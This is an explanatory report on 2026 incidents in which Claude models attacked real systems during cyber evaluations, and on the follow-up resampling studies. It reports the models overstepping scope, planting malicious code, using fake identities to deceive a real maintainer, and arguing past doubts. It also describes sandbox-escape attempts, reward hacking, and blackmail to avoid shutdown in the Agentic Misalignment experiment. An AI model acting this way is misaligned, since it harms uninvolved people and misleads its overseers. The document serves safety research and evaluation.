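The open internet connection explains how the models could reach real companies, but not what they did next. Three models received strong hints that something was wrong but found reasons to continue. Mythos 5 and the research model argued that the internet was simulated, while Opus 4.7 accepted that its target was real but assumed it had permission. The model's fault is hardest to separate from the software's in the case of the Opus 4.6 checkpoint, which might have done no harm if its first attempt to give up had worked.

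Only deleting the words "this is a simulation" might have helped with the first two models, but probably not with the others, which hadn't relied on that statement. A list of the systems in scope would have addressed all four cases more directly, and Anthropic thinks it would probably have kept Claude off the internet. The company has since set new requirements for outside evaluators.

Commentators outside the companies have mostly drawn broader lessons. Willison wrote in July that testing models' ability to attack had become "a spectacularly risky business". The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* treats the Claude incidents as one of several warning signs, alongside the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Stanciuc (2026), in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported that 51 members of the US Congress had signed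 letters calling for hearings and asking how the two companies' agents escaped their test environments. "Escaped" accurately describes what OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face, but it is misleading for Claude, which used a connection that people had left open.

*Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, a blog post by the technology company noze, argues that the September assessment contradicts the July explanation. The two accounts do conflict over what the models believed, but less over the misconfiguration, which Anthropic still regards as the immediate cause.

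METR agreed to investigate all four incidents independently. Anthropic gave it access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and let employees share confidential information with it. The agreement was for an initial eight weeks and could be extended. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026.

In a review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on that report, so it does not substitute for examining the transcripts. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. METR's president also discussed agent incidents before the US Senate in Painter (2026), *Chris Painter's testimony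 to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, but he had come to talk about OpenAI's incident at Hugging Face.

Until METR reports its findings, nearly all the evidence about why these models acted as they did comes from Anthropic, which trained them. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can check its analysis, but outsiders have only Anthropic's summaries and excerpts of the other six runs.

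## Replaying the incidents with the evidence changed

A transcript shows what a model did with one set of evidence, but not what it would have done if its prompt had lacked a sentence or a website had looked less convincing. Researchers test this by resampling, which means rerunning the model from a chosen point in the transcript, often after editing the text it sees. Much of Anthropic's September assessment relies on this method.

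Resampling works because a language model has no memory of a run apart from the text it reads. A researcher cuts the transcript just before a decision, changes or adds a line, and has the model continue as if the edited history were its own. The model's output is partly random, so the researcher repeats this many times and compares how often the harmful action occurs with and without the edit. No command reaches a real system. For replays of more than one turn, a Claude model simulated the replies from machines and websites, and a language model then graded the agent's actions.

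Anthropic also stopped the transcripts at many points and inserted questions, such as whether the systems the model was attacking were real. The answers depended on the wording. For example, the model often answered "What's going on?" differently from "Are you connected to the real internet?" Anthropic is most confident in comparisons between edited and unedited versions of a transcript, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient will tend to make the same error in both.

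### Mythos 5: more doubt, same actions

Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet when it saw them in isolation. Anthropic showed each piece of output from the incident to separate copies of the model, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of it real. During the incident, the model clearly treated new evidence as real only three times, in about 1% of its actions. In 72% it described what it saw as part of the simulation, and in 27% it didn't address whether what it saw was real.

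Anthropic takes this gap as a sign of biased reasoning, but bias doesn't explain all of it. The separate copies were asked a direct question and had not read the false statement that there was no internet access. The comparison shows that context changed how the model read the evidence, but not how much of the change came from the false label and how much from the plan the model had already adopted.

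Shortly after Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package, around action 70, it acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. That figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and to nearly zero after the first compaction, around action 870. It was still near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. The model encountered more and more working services during this period, so its doubts about the label should have grown if it had been weighing the label against the evidence.

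After a second compaction, acknowledgements jumped to about 40%. The new summary may have left out some of the reasoning behind the model's confidence, although the first summary had the opposite effect.

The central experiment tested whether stronger evidence would change what the model did. Anthropic replayed five turns from action 58, when Mythos 5 was still exploring, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to the package plan. Researchers edited the preceding output to contain signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate details, or signs of a fake one. At action 67, signs of a real system raised the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it took actions outside the test network in about 45% of replays whichever version it had read. At action 58, it did so in roughly 74% to 89% of replays, and again the edits made no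 clear difference. In one replay, the model wrote that it seemed to have found the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

Mythos 5 did not often go from saying that a target might be real to acknowledging that its actions might affect real people or systems. When researchers asked about such effects at the end of the replays, it acknowledged the possibility in 17% of replays edited to include signs of reality, 10% of unedited replays, and 3% of those edited to include signs of a simulation. These figures are very uncertain, and the true rates for the first two could easily be the same.

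Certainty that the target was real had a much larger effect. In another version, Anthropic added a line to the output stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not an emulated service or a replica. Mythos 5 then never continued with its original publishing route, but in 22% of these replays it still tried to finish the task by looking for a simulated way to publish the package.

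The model therefore seems to have needed near-proof that its target was real before it would stop, though a much lower chance of harming strangers should have been enough. At action 81, researchers asked for the probability that the target was real, and it answered 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called the figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1% or 2%. It also did this in other cases. When Mythos 5 had admitted some possibility of harm and then had to explain why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. Even if 5% had been accurate, an agent that proceeds at that level of risk will hit a real target about 50 times in 1,000 such decisions.

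Two smaller results also suggest that something besides the evidence affected Mythos 5's answers. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers given right after dangerous actions and 17% of those given after other actions, too small a difference to mean much. When researchers described the question as a private note that no operator would read, the rate rose from 13% to 27%. Anthropic suspects that the model holds back concerns when communicating with people. Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar mismatch between its answers and its conduct in the separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute.

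### How long a reminder lasts

Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 continued with its plan largely because it had already begun. To test this, researchers inserted a message shortly before some of its harmful actions. The message said that only the hosts, services and accounts named in the task were in scope. Without the message, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90% of replays when the message was the last thing it had read, in 55% when it had taken one turn since the message, in 45% after two turns and in 40% after three.

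The company calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research-model incidents. The method may exaggerate it. If the turns after an early reminder came from the original run, as seems likely, the model was reading a history in which it had already ignored the instruction several times and nobody had objected. It might reasonably conclude that the instruction didn't apply to what it was doing. A version with a few harmless turns after the reminder would help separate the effect of that history from the effect of having more text after the reminder.

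### Signs of doubt inside the model

Anthropic also looked for doubts that Mythos 5 had not written down, mainly using tools that translate a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, into words. One tool, the natural language autoencoder, describes the activations in a paragraph. Mythos 5 called its environment simulated at 234 actions, and for 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's description contained a signal that the environment was real. A second tool scores how closely activations resemble those that usually come before a given word. It detected words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences about a simulation, compared with 8.2% in comparable text.

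These results are weak because the autoencoder can produce false descriptions, and one such as "the network is real" could reflect how realistic the output looked rather than a conclusion the model had drawn. For 4% of the answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless, the autoencoder's descriptions showed signs of rationalisation, including the phrase "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, so the phrase may only describe the text. The company regards the internal evidence as inconclusive on its own, and it found no sign that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

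### The research model: belief in both directions

The unreleased research model had at least tested whether the internet was real. When Anthropic showed another copy of the model each piece of evidence from that investigation separately, the copy judged that 66% of it pointed to a real system. In the original run, the model had judged that 31% pointed to a real system, 38% pointed to a simulation and 24% was ambiguous, and it took no position on the rest. The model concluded that it was in a simulation in 75% of replays of the whole investigation, so its original mistake was not a one-off.

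When asked afterwards whether it had been biased, the model admitted this at least in part in all of its answers and fully in 60% of them. In 28% of the answers, it went on to say that the environment was real. But the model had first been told that it treated evidence of a simulation as decisive and explained away evidence to the contrary. Language models tend to agree with such suggestions, so these admissions add little to the comparison of how it had read the evidence.

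Unlike Mythos 5, this model changed its behaviour when researchers changed its stated belief. In unedited replays from the point where it had recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions 5.5% of the time. When researchers replaced the company's name with a fictional one, it never did. They also wrote the opening of the model's reasoning themselves. The model backed off 0% of the time when they wrote that it was in a simulation, 100% when they wrote that the situation was real, and 14% when they wrote a neutral opening. Forcing words into a model's reasoning is a drastic intervention, and even the neutral opening had some effect, but the insertion alone can't explain the difference between 0% and 100%.

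We can't tell from the low rate of stopping in the unedited replays how long the attack would otherwise have continued. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 200 actions about two times in three. If a replay that starts badly tends to stay bad, the attack might continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

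The model's behavior also depended on more than its belief about whether the internet was real. In another set of replays, researchers gave it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. It correctly concluded this and never attacked the real systems, but in every replay it began looking for other, simulated targets. An agent that keeps searching for targets has many opportunities to mistake a real machine for a permitted one.

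Giving the model a way to quit made a large difference. Researchers changed its instructions to say that it could use a command to end the task without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible and it gave a valid reason. The model quit within four turns in every replay that started when it discovered its target was down, but within ten turns in only 40% of those that started later, when it was debating whether the internet was real. Momentum could explain the drop, but so could the requirement for a valid reason, because a dead target is a much clearer fault than a suspicious internet connection. A working exit could therefore prevent some attacks without changing what the model believes about its environment.

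### Opus 4.7: permission mattered more than reality

Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as real, so it was expected to continue when given more evidence of that, and it usually did. Anthropic inserted a domain registration record showing that the company had existed for years. The model acted against the site in about 67% of replays with the record and 69% without it. These figures include replays in which it only read pages or user data. It tried to change data, get around a login or scan the system in 17% of replays with the record and 21% without it.

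Next, researchers added a banner to the site's output saying it was a production system and access was not permitted. The total fell to about 23%, almost all of it reading, and attempts at anything more aggressive fell to 2%. A more forceful note in the user's turn, stating that access was prohibited, reduced the total to zero.

The banner is an environment label and it worked, but it also contained a prohibition, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the word "production". The prohibition probably accounted for most of the effect, since the registration record, which was evidence of a real business, had changed almost nothing. A banner reading only "PRODUCTION" might have repeated information Opus 4.7 already had without correcting its mistaken assumption about permission.

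The model's answers fit this explanation. When asked at various points during the attack, it agreed 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that the model itself was authorised to access the system. Asked to divide its confidence among three possibilities, it gave an average of 47% to a real company cooperating with the organisers, 27% to a system built for the exercise and 25% to a real company with no connection to the exercise.

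Without prompting, the model questioned who owned the site or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of replays. When researchers asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model answered every time that it had no such authorisation. The question may have hinted at the right answer, but the model also had the facts needed to reach it. In one reply it listed actions it should not have taken, including a request that had probably deleted a real user's account, and stopped trying to get the flag.

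The Opus 4.6 checkpoint made the same assumption. It always answered that it was authorised, and never that its targets were most likely unrelated to the exercise. Anthropic did not run resampling experiments on that incident, so there is no test of whether a prohibition would have stopped the checkpoint.

### Other models at the same decision points

Models reading the same transcript attacked at different rates, so the false label was not enough to cause an attack. Anthropic used nine models to replay the single turn in which Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, its successor Mythos 5.1 about 85%, and Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 every time.

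The newer models did not always do better. When the research model was about to attack its neighbours, Opus 5 almost never held back, while the much older Opus 4.6 held back about 85% of the time. At the later point where the research model had recognised a real company, Mythos 5.1 stopped most often, but only in about 14% of replays.

Each original model ranked at or near the bottom on its own transcript. This is partly a selection effect, since Anthropic chose these moments because that model had gone wrong there. A model may also abandon a plan more readily if it did not write the plan itself. For both reasons, the replays are a poor guide to how often the newer models would cause such an incident themselves.

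### Rebuilding the exercises

Anthropic built new scenarios to see what models would do from the beginning. It used its automated auditor, a language model that invents an environment and plays everyone in it. The capture-the-flag scenarios had no solution within the stated scope, and the auditor tried to draw out bad behaviour. A run counted as severely harmful if the model, for example, planted a malicious package, faked an identity, deceived a person or broke into an outside system.

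Another set of scenarios came from ordinary work in software engineering, data and machine learning, and running computer systems. The model could not finish these tasks without probing or breaking out of its sandbox. The table lists the models in Anthropic's order and gives the share of runs in which each caused severe harm or tried to leave the sandbox.

| Model | Severe harm, capture-the-flag scenario | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
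|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic emphasises that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5. In the capture-the-flag scenario, though, both did somewhat worse than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which were involved in the real incidents, so the figures don't show steady improvement across generations. The company also describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, although Sonnet 4.6 ranks higher in its own chart. The sandbox results show a clearer improvement and suggest the problem extends beyond hacking exercises.

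In every severely harmful capture-the-flag run, the model said it believed something was fake. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but dismissed the people it met as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also caused severe harm only when they said they were in a simulation. They concluded this less often than Mythos 5 did, and were less likely to do harm even when they did conclude it.

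This could mean that the belief made the models more willing to act, or that the models were going to act anyway and wrote down a justification. Anthropic did not repeat its tests for biased reasoning on these runs. It also does not report how often Mythos 5 called the environment fake and then behaved well, which would help show whether the belief made harm more likely.

A more basic difficulty is that the models correctly identified the environments as simulations. Messages supposedly from people sometimes read like a language model's work because a language model had written them. A model that infers it is in a simulation and breaks into an imaginary company harms nobody. Its conduct is worrying only if it would make the same inference about a real company, and we cannot tell from these runs how often it would. The auditor's persistence and the impossible tasks probably also raised the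 rates above those in ordinary use.

### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic searched for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. The search began with 12 new scenarios designed to elicit the behaviour. Each model went through them five times, and a language model scored the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Opus 5 averaged about 1.7 and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, worse than the earlier Mythos Preview at 2.4 but slightly better than any of the older Opus and Sonnet models tested.

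Given this last result, biased reasoning can't be the full explanation. Opus 4.6, for example, reasoned worse than Mythos 5 on this scale but caused severe harm about a quarter as often in the capture-the-flag scenario. Mythos 5 must differ in some other way, perhaps in how far it will go to reach a solution once it has justified bypassing an obstacle.

Milder cases appeared during reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. A classifier flagged about 2% to 4% of training episodes as ones where the model recognised a constraint and argued its way around it. In 42.1% of the flagged Mythos 5 episodes, the largest group, the model reasoned in effect that the tests wouldn't check for a violation. In others, it relied on loopholes, guessed at the answer key or made up excuses for giving up. The argument "this isn't real" accounted for only 0.5%. Most of the training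 tasks offered other excuses, so this suggests that the model has a general habit of arguing past constraints and can use a simulation label to do so when one is available.

Anthropic also searched for reckless or dishonest actions that the model justified by calling its environment simulated. It found them in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, mostly in tasks on mock websites where the intended solution was missing because of a fault. In these episodes the model guessed passwords, reset other people's accounts or made up personal information. In one, it bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that this was only a sandbox. The label was accurate in these cases, but the model could not reliably know whether it would be accurate the next time. The behaviour became rarer as training went on, so the rewards do not seem to have steadily reinforced it.

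The most direct evidence about training comes from environments that teach a model to accept failure. In one type, researchers make an ordinary task impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle, and reward the model only for stopping. When Anthropic continued training a half-trained version of Mythos 5 with more of these environments, its average score for biased reasoning fell from 5.2 to 2.8. The released Mythos 5, trained from the same starting point without them, averaged 4.1. The improvement in invented scenarios may not carry over fully to a 30-hour run, but it supports Anthropic's view that leaving these environments out was a mistake.

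Training that rewards cheating can push a model in the other direction. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a version of Opus 4.8 that the company deliberately trained on 80 faulty environments, where models could earn rewards without doing the task properly (reward hacking). In a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, this version attacked the simulated site in 38% of runs, while the standard Opus 4.8 and seven other released models never did. All of them had read that they were in a cybersecurity evaluation and that exploiting an unrelated weakness would not count, so the extra training explains the difference between the two versions of Opus 4.8.

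### Cause or convenient excuse

The most direct test of the label would be to remove the false statement from the prompt, but none of the experiments Anthropic describes did this. Deleting it at action 67 would not be enough, because by then Mythos 5 had repeated the idea in its own reasoning. Researchers would need to start new runs in a sealed copy of the exercise, include the statement in half of them, and compare how many runs with and without it led to an attack. Until someone does this, researchers have to infer the label's contribution from experiments that weakened the belief it encouraged.

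Weakening the belief had very little effect on Mythos 5 until the belief was gone entirely. This fits an agent that is committed to its task and treats any remaining doubt about reality as a reason to continue, rather than one that carefully estimates the risk to other people and acts accordingly. But Mythos 5 didn't ignore the unambiguous line, as an agent that cared only about the flag would have. It apparently needed an excuse to continue, which the label helped to provide.

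An excuse in this sense can still cause harm, since the attack may not happen without it. How much a developer gains by removing it depends on whether the model can find another. Mythos 5 sometimes accepted that the machines were real but decided that the people were not. Opus 4.7 proceeded without claiming that anything was simulated. The research model provides the best evidence that belief directly affects behavior, although it too looked for new targets when it learned the truth.

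These conclusions rest on very few events. Anthropic analysed three incidents in depth, and replaying one transcript hundreds of times measures the model's behaviour precisely in that situation but not in others. Most replays also began many steps into the model's course of action, so they are better evidence of what would have stopped an attack than of what started it. Language models did most of the grading, and the company checked only part of their work by hand. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how far to trust a model's account of its reasoning.

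The practical advice does not depend on settling that. In August, before finishing the experiments, Anthropic conceded that the false statement about internet access may have led Claude to question whether the systems it saw were real. It now asks evaluators to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". An instruction still applies if someone misconfigures the network. Evaluators should also state which targets and actions are in scope, and confirm before a run that the challenge has a solution. The scope reminders quickly lost their effect on Mythos 5, so a single instruction at the start of a 30-hour run may not be enough.

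## An agent with intended internet access: the UK AI Security Institute's test, July 2026

On 25 July, two days after Anthropic began searching its transcripts for attacks on real systems, Mythos 5 started another such attack during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). This time, nobody had told the model that it had no internet access. AISI had deliberately given its test agents open internet access so that they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would, and it had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* stresses that no model escaped from a sandbox.

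In the prompt, AISI accurately described the environment as a capture-the-flag competition and told the agent that it could install extra software. The task listed three networks to attack and a few machines to leave alone, but included no rule about people and projects on the public internet. AISI acknowledges that it didn't tell agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet connection. It had assumed that models with safety training would not need such instructions.

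### Ten runs out of 122

AISI ran seven models 122 times in total to compare a new practice network with an existing one. It found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run out of 35 (3%). The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

AISI's rate of 1 run in 12 is far higher than the 1 in 23,500 that Anthropic found in its first review, but AISI included failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only successful break-ins. Also, every agent in AISI's test had internet access, while most of the runs Anthropic searched may not have had it.

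The nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share and develop code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It explained how to reuse the accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. The 21% may therefore overstate how often Mythos 5 would go out of scope without such help.

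According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), in the most serious run Mythos 5 first tried methods the task allowed. When these failed, it concluded that its target obtained software from GitHub and looked for a project it could tamper with. It found one by searching for words that matched the theme of the exercise. The project's maintainer was a real developer with no connection to the test.

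Mythos 5 proposed a change containing malicious code and emailed the maintainer to ask for approval. An outside developer examined the code and warned that it was malicious. The model then used fake identities to vouch for the change, called the problem an "honest mistake", and pretended to fix it while trying to put the malicious code back. The maintainer never accepted the change, and the run ended when the model used up its token allowance.

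In other runs, Mythos 5 repeatedly guessed the password of the computer running the evaluation, put malware on a file-sharing service and tried to log in to a real developer's account. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but says that in several cases human vigilance narrowly prevented it. Its security team noticed the activity on 28 July only because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour.

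### Sixteen corrections

The model got the idea that the maintainer was unreal partly from its own summary of its earlier work, where it had stated as fact that the maintainer was an AI agent. Its evidence was that the project contained an instruction file for Anthropic's coding assistant, but many human programmers also keep such files in their projects.

AISI (2026) returned to the incident on 23 October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. In the accompanying paper, Järviniemi and colleagues tested the effect of correcting that summary. They cut the transcript just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the agent was on the live public internet and not in a sandbox, that nothing in the practice network used the project, that the maintainers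 were outside the authorised targets, and that the attack would affect real people.

The researchers tested nine versions, with from none to all 16 of the clarifications, and ran each 25 times, for 225 runs per model. Each run lasted up to 50 turns, with simulated replies. They counted a run as an attack if the model harmed the maintainer, tried to, or prepared to.

Adding clarifications did not make Mythos 5 attack less often. With all 16 in place, it attacked in all 25 runs. The sample is small, but a true attack rate below about 86% is unlikely. The clarifications did change the model's answers to direct questions. Once the summary contained about four, the model answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

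The researchers then added a section to the summary headed "DO NOT ATTACK", in which they also told the model to undo what it had already done to the maintainers. Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 runs, down from 25. Järviniemi and colleagues rightly find those three runs concerning, but this edit also had by far the largest effect of any they made to the summary.

The list of next steps in the summary probably weakened the effect of the clarifications. Even the fully corrected summary ranked the malicious change among those steps, with a note that it would not lead to the flag. A model resuming from this summary read many reasons not to attack alongside what appeared to be its own plan to attack. Testing a summary with the clarifications but without the plan would show how much of the persistence came from the plan.

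Three other Claude models (Mythos 5.1, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8) and two OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) also frequently continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. Opus 5.5 never attacked. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch between answers and actions in just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Models that stopped usually did not undo their earlier actions against the maintainer.

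### How an accurate label became an excuse

When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave reasons that could not support its answer. The researchers catalogued 15 such reasons, all for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. The most common, cited in 90% of responses, was the instruction file. Mythos 5 also argued that the exercise must have a reliable solution (34%) and that a real competition would never authorise an attack on an outsider (17%).

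In its argument about authorisation, Mythos 5 correctly assumed that its task was a capture-the-flag competition and that responsible organisers would not have approved an attack on a stranger. It then inferred that its victim was not a stranger, when it should have inferred that it had gone outside the competition. The model could make this mistake even with an accurate label, by applying it to people the label didn't cover.

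Researchers also questioned the model after every turn in the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications. As the attack went on, it increasingly replied that the maintainer was simulated and that attacking would help with the task. New evidence doesn't explain the change. Opus 5 graded what the model had seen and found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, no evidence either way in six, and evidence for a link in one. Mythos 5 had lost its doubts in a similar way before it published the malicious package in Anthropic's incident.

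Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, though they had little information about how Anthropic trained it. Their description of the pattern has better support. Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than less capable Claude models did, so a simple lack of ability is unlikely to explain them.

### A hundred new scenarios

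The replays all began with an attack already under way. To see how often models would start one, the researchers wrote 100 hacking challenges, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts on a permitted target. Everything the models could reach was simulated. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason models gave in their chain of thought for not doing so.

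| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
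| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two models that scored zero gave different reasons for not attacking. Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be wrong or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that it would not work. A more capable model that reasoned like GPT-5.5 might well attack. OpenAI's later models did attack more often, as AISI had already reported in September in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret, however, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the replies it was getting were fabricated. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because the model ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

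Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they also much more often raised the possibility that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of its runs. The researchers therefore don't know how much of the difference comes from real improvement and how much comes from the newer models behaving well because of a suspected test.

Mythos 5 described internet services such as GitHub as real more often than as simulated, as did every other model except GPT-6 Astra. A belief that everything was fake therefore does not easily explain Mythos 5's 60%.

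### Anthropic's assessment

Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day as AISI's follow-up. The two organisations had shared transcripts and discussed their findings, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than if they had worked separately. AISI has also given the transcripts to METR for an independent review.

Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models tested and that newer Claude models attacked much less, but they differ on why. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models had recognised the test. Both could be right. Anthropic has an interest in the more flattering explanation, but it also knows what changed in training, and its September experiment showed that training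 on impossible tasks reduces biased reasoning. However, that experiment used a version of Mythos 5, so we can't infer from it how much training reduced attacks by the newer models.

Anthropic considers the incident about as serious as the one in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes the company as calling the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". In August, AISI said its evidence gave a mixed picture of what the agent had understood. An agent that took the maintainer for a scripted character would still have had to fool that character to get its code approved, so its efforts to hide the malicious code are not evidence that it knew it was deceiving a person.

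Anthropic writes that the actions "impacted real people and organizations", while AISI says it found no real-world harm. Both statements can be true, because a developer who has to argue with several fake accounts about malicious code has been affected even if the attack fails.

### Correct information once an attack has begun

Accurate facts about the maintainer changed what Mythos 5 said about the attack but did not stop it, while an order not to attack stopped it in most runs. Opus 4.7 had also responded much more to a prohibition than to evidence that its target was real. But one of AISI's 16 clarifications already excluded the maintainers from the authorised targets, and Mythos 5 attacked anyway. The "DO NOT ATTACK" section was a direct order, had its own heading and came at the end of the summary, after the plan. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

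Orders can also fail to restrain an agent, especially if they make the task impossible. In some of the original runs, AISI mistakenly prohibited the agent from using a network that the intended solution required. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of 10 such runs. It may have guessed that the rule was an error, but an agent that overrides rules it thinks are mistaken will sometimes override a correct one. The faulty prompt doesn't explain the whole incident, because some agents went out of scope even with correct instructions.

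Correct information would probably help more if it came earlier. Mythos 5.1 often continued the attack that Mythos 5 had begun, but it tried to deliver malicious code in only one of its 300 runs in the 100 new scenarios. The scenarios differed in other ways too, so this isn't a clean comparison. In Anthropic's replays, the explicit statement that made Mythos 5 abandon its publishing route also reached it before it had published anything. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 had already posted a malicious message to the maintainer's project. Nobody has yet tested what effect AISI's 16 facts would have in the task prompt, before the agent has committed to a plan.

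AISI no longer relies on the agent's judgement for this. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could resume most of its work, with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of each run.

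## Believing one is tested and believing nothing is real: the experiments compared

Mythos 5 knew throughout the UK test that it was in a capture-the-flag competition, but it still attacked a stranger's project. In other experiments, models behave better when they notice a test. The description "the model thinks it's a test" can therefore predict opposite behaviour, largely because it can refer to either evaluation awareness or simulation belief.

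Evaluation awareness gives a model a reason to do whatever it expects the judge to reward, which is often to behave well. Simulation belief removes a reason to hold back, because the model thinks nobody can get hurt. The two often occur together. For example, an agent in a hacking exercise usually knows it is being scored and assumes the organisers built its target.

### The blackmail experiment

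*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., Anthropic, June 2025) tested models in invented situations where they could advance their goals by doing harm. In the best-known one, the model works as an assistant at a fictional company. It learns from emails that the company may shut it down, and that it could prevent this by blackmailing the chief technology officer.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a safety report on a later model, says all the leading models in the original experiment were "surprisingly likely to engage in blackmail". These included Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Earlier Claude models often acknowledged in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical, then decided it was justified in this case. Anthropic says it has never seen Claude do anything comparable in real use.

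Sonnet 4.5 behaved very differently, taking deceptive actions twice in about 52,000 prompts. Anthropic drew these from an expanded set of scenarios, in which the model could also sabotage a competing AI's research or frame a user for serious crimes. Sonnet 4.5 was also much more likely than earlier models to consider that it might be in a test, so its good record could reflect better values, recognition of the test, or both. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, could not rule out that this recognition partly explained its low rates of deception.

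The problem soon affected what developers and evaluators were willing to publish. Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation for withholding the full results of these scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5. The model had often said it was in a test, and the company suspected that it also knew this when it didn't say so. *Agentic Misalignment* had become a poor guide to what such a model would do in a real emergency. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being evaluated.

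### Sorting runs by what the model wrote

Sorting the runs by what the model wrote is one way to look for an effect of belief. Anthropic reports that models rarely take harmful actions when they write that they are being evaluated, and cites the same observation from a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research (Schoen and colleagues, 2025).

This pattern does not prove that the belief caused the restraint. Suppose a researcher runs two blackmail scenarios 100 times each. The first is crude. The model calls it a test in 80 runs, and blackmails someone in 10% of runs whatever it believes. The second is subtler and more tempting. The model calls it a test in only 20 runs, and blackmails someone in 60% of runs, again whatever it believes. Across all 200 runs, the blackmail rate is 20% when the model called the scenario a test and 50% when it didn't, even though the belief had no effect.

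A model may also decide to refuse first and then mention a possible test as one more reason for refusing. This may have happened in Anthropic's capture-the-flag scenarios.

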